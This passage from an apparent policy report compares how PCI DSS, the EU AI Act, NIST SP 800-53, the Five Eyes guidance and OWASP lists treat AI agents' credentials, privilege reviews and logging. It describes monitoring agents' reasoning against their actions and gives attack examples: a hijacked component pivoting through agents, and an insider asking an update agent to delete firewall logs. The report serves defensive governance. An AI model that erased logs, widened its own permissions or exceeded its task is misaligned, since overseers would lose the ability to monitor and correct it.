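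| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and their contractors | Revision 5 dates from 2020 | Optional control on stored credentials | Required | Required for most systems |
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | 1 May 2026 | Not named | Recommended | Recommended |
| OWASP lists | Nobody | 2025 | Leaks listed as a risk | Recommended in part | Excess access listed as a risk |

### Payment cards

PCI DSS is a standard created by the card companies, not a law, and banks include it in their contracts with businesses that accept cards. Its rule on software accounts, set out in WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, requires a company to review these accounts periodically, check that their access still suits their function, correct any access that doesn't, and have management confirm the result. The rule became mandatory on 31 March 2025, according to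 BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*. An agent with its own account would fall under it, so this is the clearest binding requirement for privilege review of agents.

The company chooses the interval in a written risk analysis that describes what it is protecting and what could go wrong, and explains why the interval is short enough. It revisits the analysis at least once a year. The standard sets a maximum interval of six months for people's accounts, as myctrl.tools shows. If the shop were covered, it would have to review Lena's account at least every six months, but could review the support agent's account once a year if it could justify that interval. The assistant on Lena's laptop would fall under the six-month rule because it uses her login.

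The standard also requires daily log reviews for systems that handle card data. For less sensitive systems, such as stock control, the company again sets its own review interval, according to the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard.

WithPCI's *8.6.3 Passwords/passphrases for any application and system accounts are protected against misuse* requires a company to change these passwords periodically and whenever it suspects or confirms a compromise. Requirement 8.6.2 forbids hardcoding some of them in scripts and configuration files. A scanner is a good way to check for hardcoded passwords, but neither rule requires one. Both rules refer to passwords and passphrases, so it is less clear whether they cover API keys.

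The shop probably doesn't have to follow 7.2.5.1. TrustedSec's *Must I TRA?* describes the requirement as applying to many companies that use SAQ D, the longest of the standard's self-assessment questionnaires. A small shop whose customers enter their card numbers on the payment company's own page usually fills in a much shorter questionnaire. The support agent can issue refunds without handling a card number.

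### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help people identify risks and major changes to a system, and monitor it in use. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to do the same and to monitor how the system operates.

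Article 12 lists specific things to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The aai-institute explains that for other high-risk systems, a company must decide what to record based on the system's purpose and risks. The company could perhaps comply without recording which credential an agent used.

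*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much stricter reading. It says that even logging every tool call, model version and error isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight. This explanation of failures seems right, but the paper's reading requires much more than the wording of Article 12 does.

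The duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

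Most agents in this field fall outside these duties. The stand-alone category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so it would include an agent that ranks the shop's job applicants but not the support agent or an ordinary coding agent. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components, which the amending law narrows to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users or automate work don't qualify as safety components.

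The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Most of the agents in the known incidents of 2026 were in training or tests, so these logging duties would have done little about those incidents even if already in force.

EU data protection law still requires the shop to protect its customers' data, whatever software it uses. The law also sets a deadline for reporting a breach of personal data, but the time allowed is counted from when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a company that takes eight weeks to notice one can still report it on time.

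### NIST's controls and the missing overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must follow. The Department of Education, for example, also requires its contractors and outside service providers to comply with its access standards, which are based on the catalogue. Adoption is voluntary for private companies. Five of the controls matter most here.

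| Control | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Approve, monitor and review accounts, and remove them under its own policy |
| AC-6(7), review of user privileges | Check whether privileges are still needed, and remove or reassign them if necessary |
| AU-6, audit record review | Review logs for unusual activity and report what it finds |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Watch systems for attacks and unauthorised use |
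| IA-5(7), embedded credentials | Keep unencrypted, unchanging credentials out of applications and scripts |

AC-6(7) and AC-2 leave each organisation to set how often reviews take place, as the Department of Education does in its access standard.

The catalogue is weakest on secrets. NIST sorts its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Open Security Architecture's list puts the general protection of credentials in the moderate and high baselines but gives no level for IA-5(7), the control on embedded credentials, so an agency must choose to add it. The control is fairly strict. Under the older version reproduced in Tenable's *No Embedded Unencrypted Static Authenticators*, even an encrypted password counts as unencrypted if a program can use it as stored. But the control concerns where developers store credentials, so it would not address a key that an agent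 pastes into a chat.

Several controls fit agents poorly because NIST wrote them with people in mind. AC-2 mentions service accounts, so it covers an agent's account. But it requires someone to notify the account's manager when a user leaves, changes jobs or no longer needs certain information. An agent's job changes when a developer edits its prompt, and personnel departments don't report those edits.

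Another control, AC-6(8), prevents selected software from running with more privileges than the person using it. It is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which people gain extra privileges through a program. But applied literally to the support agent, it would block every refund, because the customer who opens a ticket has no right to issue one. The shop could leave the agent off the list of selected software, but it would then need another safeguard, such as checking each refund against the order.

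NIST plans to adapt the catalogue through overlays, which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents could set the review interval that the catalogue leaves blank and explain what counts as a change of job. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the first public draft would come in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September.

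That draft appears to be late. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* contained only an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI, not agents. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers may need to search for both names.

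### The Five Eyes guidance

The US cyber security agency CISA (2026), which wrote the guidance with five other agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The shop's support agent would probably not meet this advice while its order key can read every customer's record.

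The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's authorisation at every request, not only when it starts. In their example, a support agent relies on a stored approval, and an attacker who takes over a scheduling component uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, and any authority it passes to another agent should expire and leave a record.

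Each agent should also have its own identity and keys, and use temporary credentials instead of long-lived ones. The company should keep a register of its agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A privilege review could start from this register.

The agencies advise monitoring an agent's reasoning, memory and tool calls as well as its final output. They want several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. They also want alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its actions. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. These rules would have caught the request in another of the agencies' examples, in which an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs".

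The guidance recommends regular audits of identity and privilege changes but gives no interval. It doesn't mention secret scanning by name, and its closest recommendation is data loss prevention tuned to agents' behaviour.

A small company may also struggle to know where to begin, because the document lists more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. The shop can't adopt some of them on its own. For example, its payment company probably doesn't support a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Narrowing the order key's access would be cheaper and would protect every customer's record at once.

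### OWASP's lists

OWASP's *Non-Human Identities Top 10* (2025) ranks the risks of accounts and keys that belong to software. Failure to retire them, as with Barracuda's key, ranks first. Leaked secrets rank second, excess privileges fifth and long-lived secrets seventh. Using one identity for several programs, as the shop does with its order key, ranks ninth.

OWASP's separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, puts identity and privilege abuse third. Aikido, a security company, gives examples such as server keys left in an agent's memory and authority passed between agents without limits. Its remedies include short-lived credentials, permissions for a single task and an authorisation check on every action. Both lists help a company find risks it has overlooked, but neither sets a standard for how well a control has to work.

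### Why there are so few numbers

These texts contain some numbers, such as six months between reviews of people's accounts and six months of log storage. They set no minimum recall for a secret scanner, so a company could meet every requirement described here with a scanner that misses half of all leaked passwords. They also set no maximum time for noticing that an agent has gone outside its task.

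One reason not to require a minimum recall is that measured recall depends heavily on the test. If a law required 80%, Gitleaks would pass on the academic dataset and fail on Apiiro's files, and vendors would choose the test they pass.

A maximum detection time could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare access after almost eight weeks by searching its old records. Under a 30-day limit, that search would have put OpenAI in breach, while a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

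Risks also differ too much for one figure to suit everyone. SP 800-53 has to work for both payroll systems and public websites, and an agent that issues refunds needs more frequent review than one that only summarises public documents. Any figure might also be out of date before a slow standards process could change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that methods for evaluating agents' security are still developing and can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

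These objections are much weaker for steps a company controls. A rule could set a maximum time for revoking a confirmed leaked key or responding to a serious alert. It could also require a company to plant test secrets twice a year and record how many its scanner finds, without setting a pass mark. An auditor could check all of this from the company's records, without knowing how many incidents the company had missed.

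PCI DSS offers a reasonable compromise on review intervals, because a company can choose its own interval but has to justify it in writing. However, a company under pressure to save money can probably justify a long one. NIST's overlay for agents could reduce this problem by suggesting a default, such as 90 days, and requiring agencies to explain any longer interval. It should also require a review whenever an agent gets a new model or tool.
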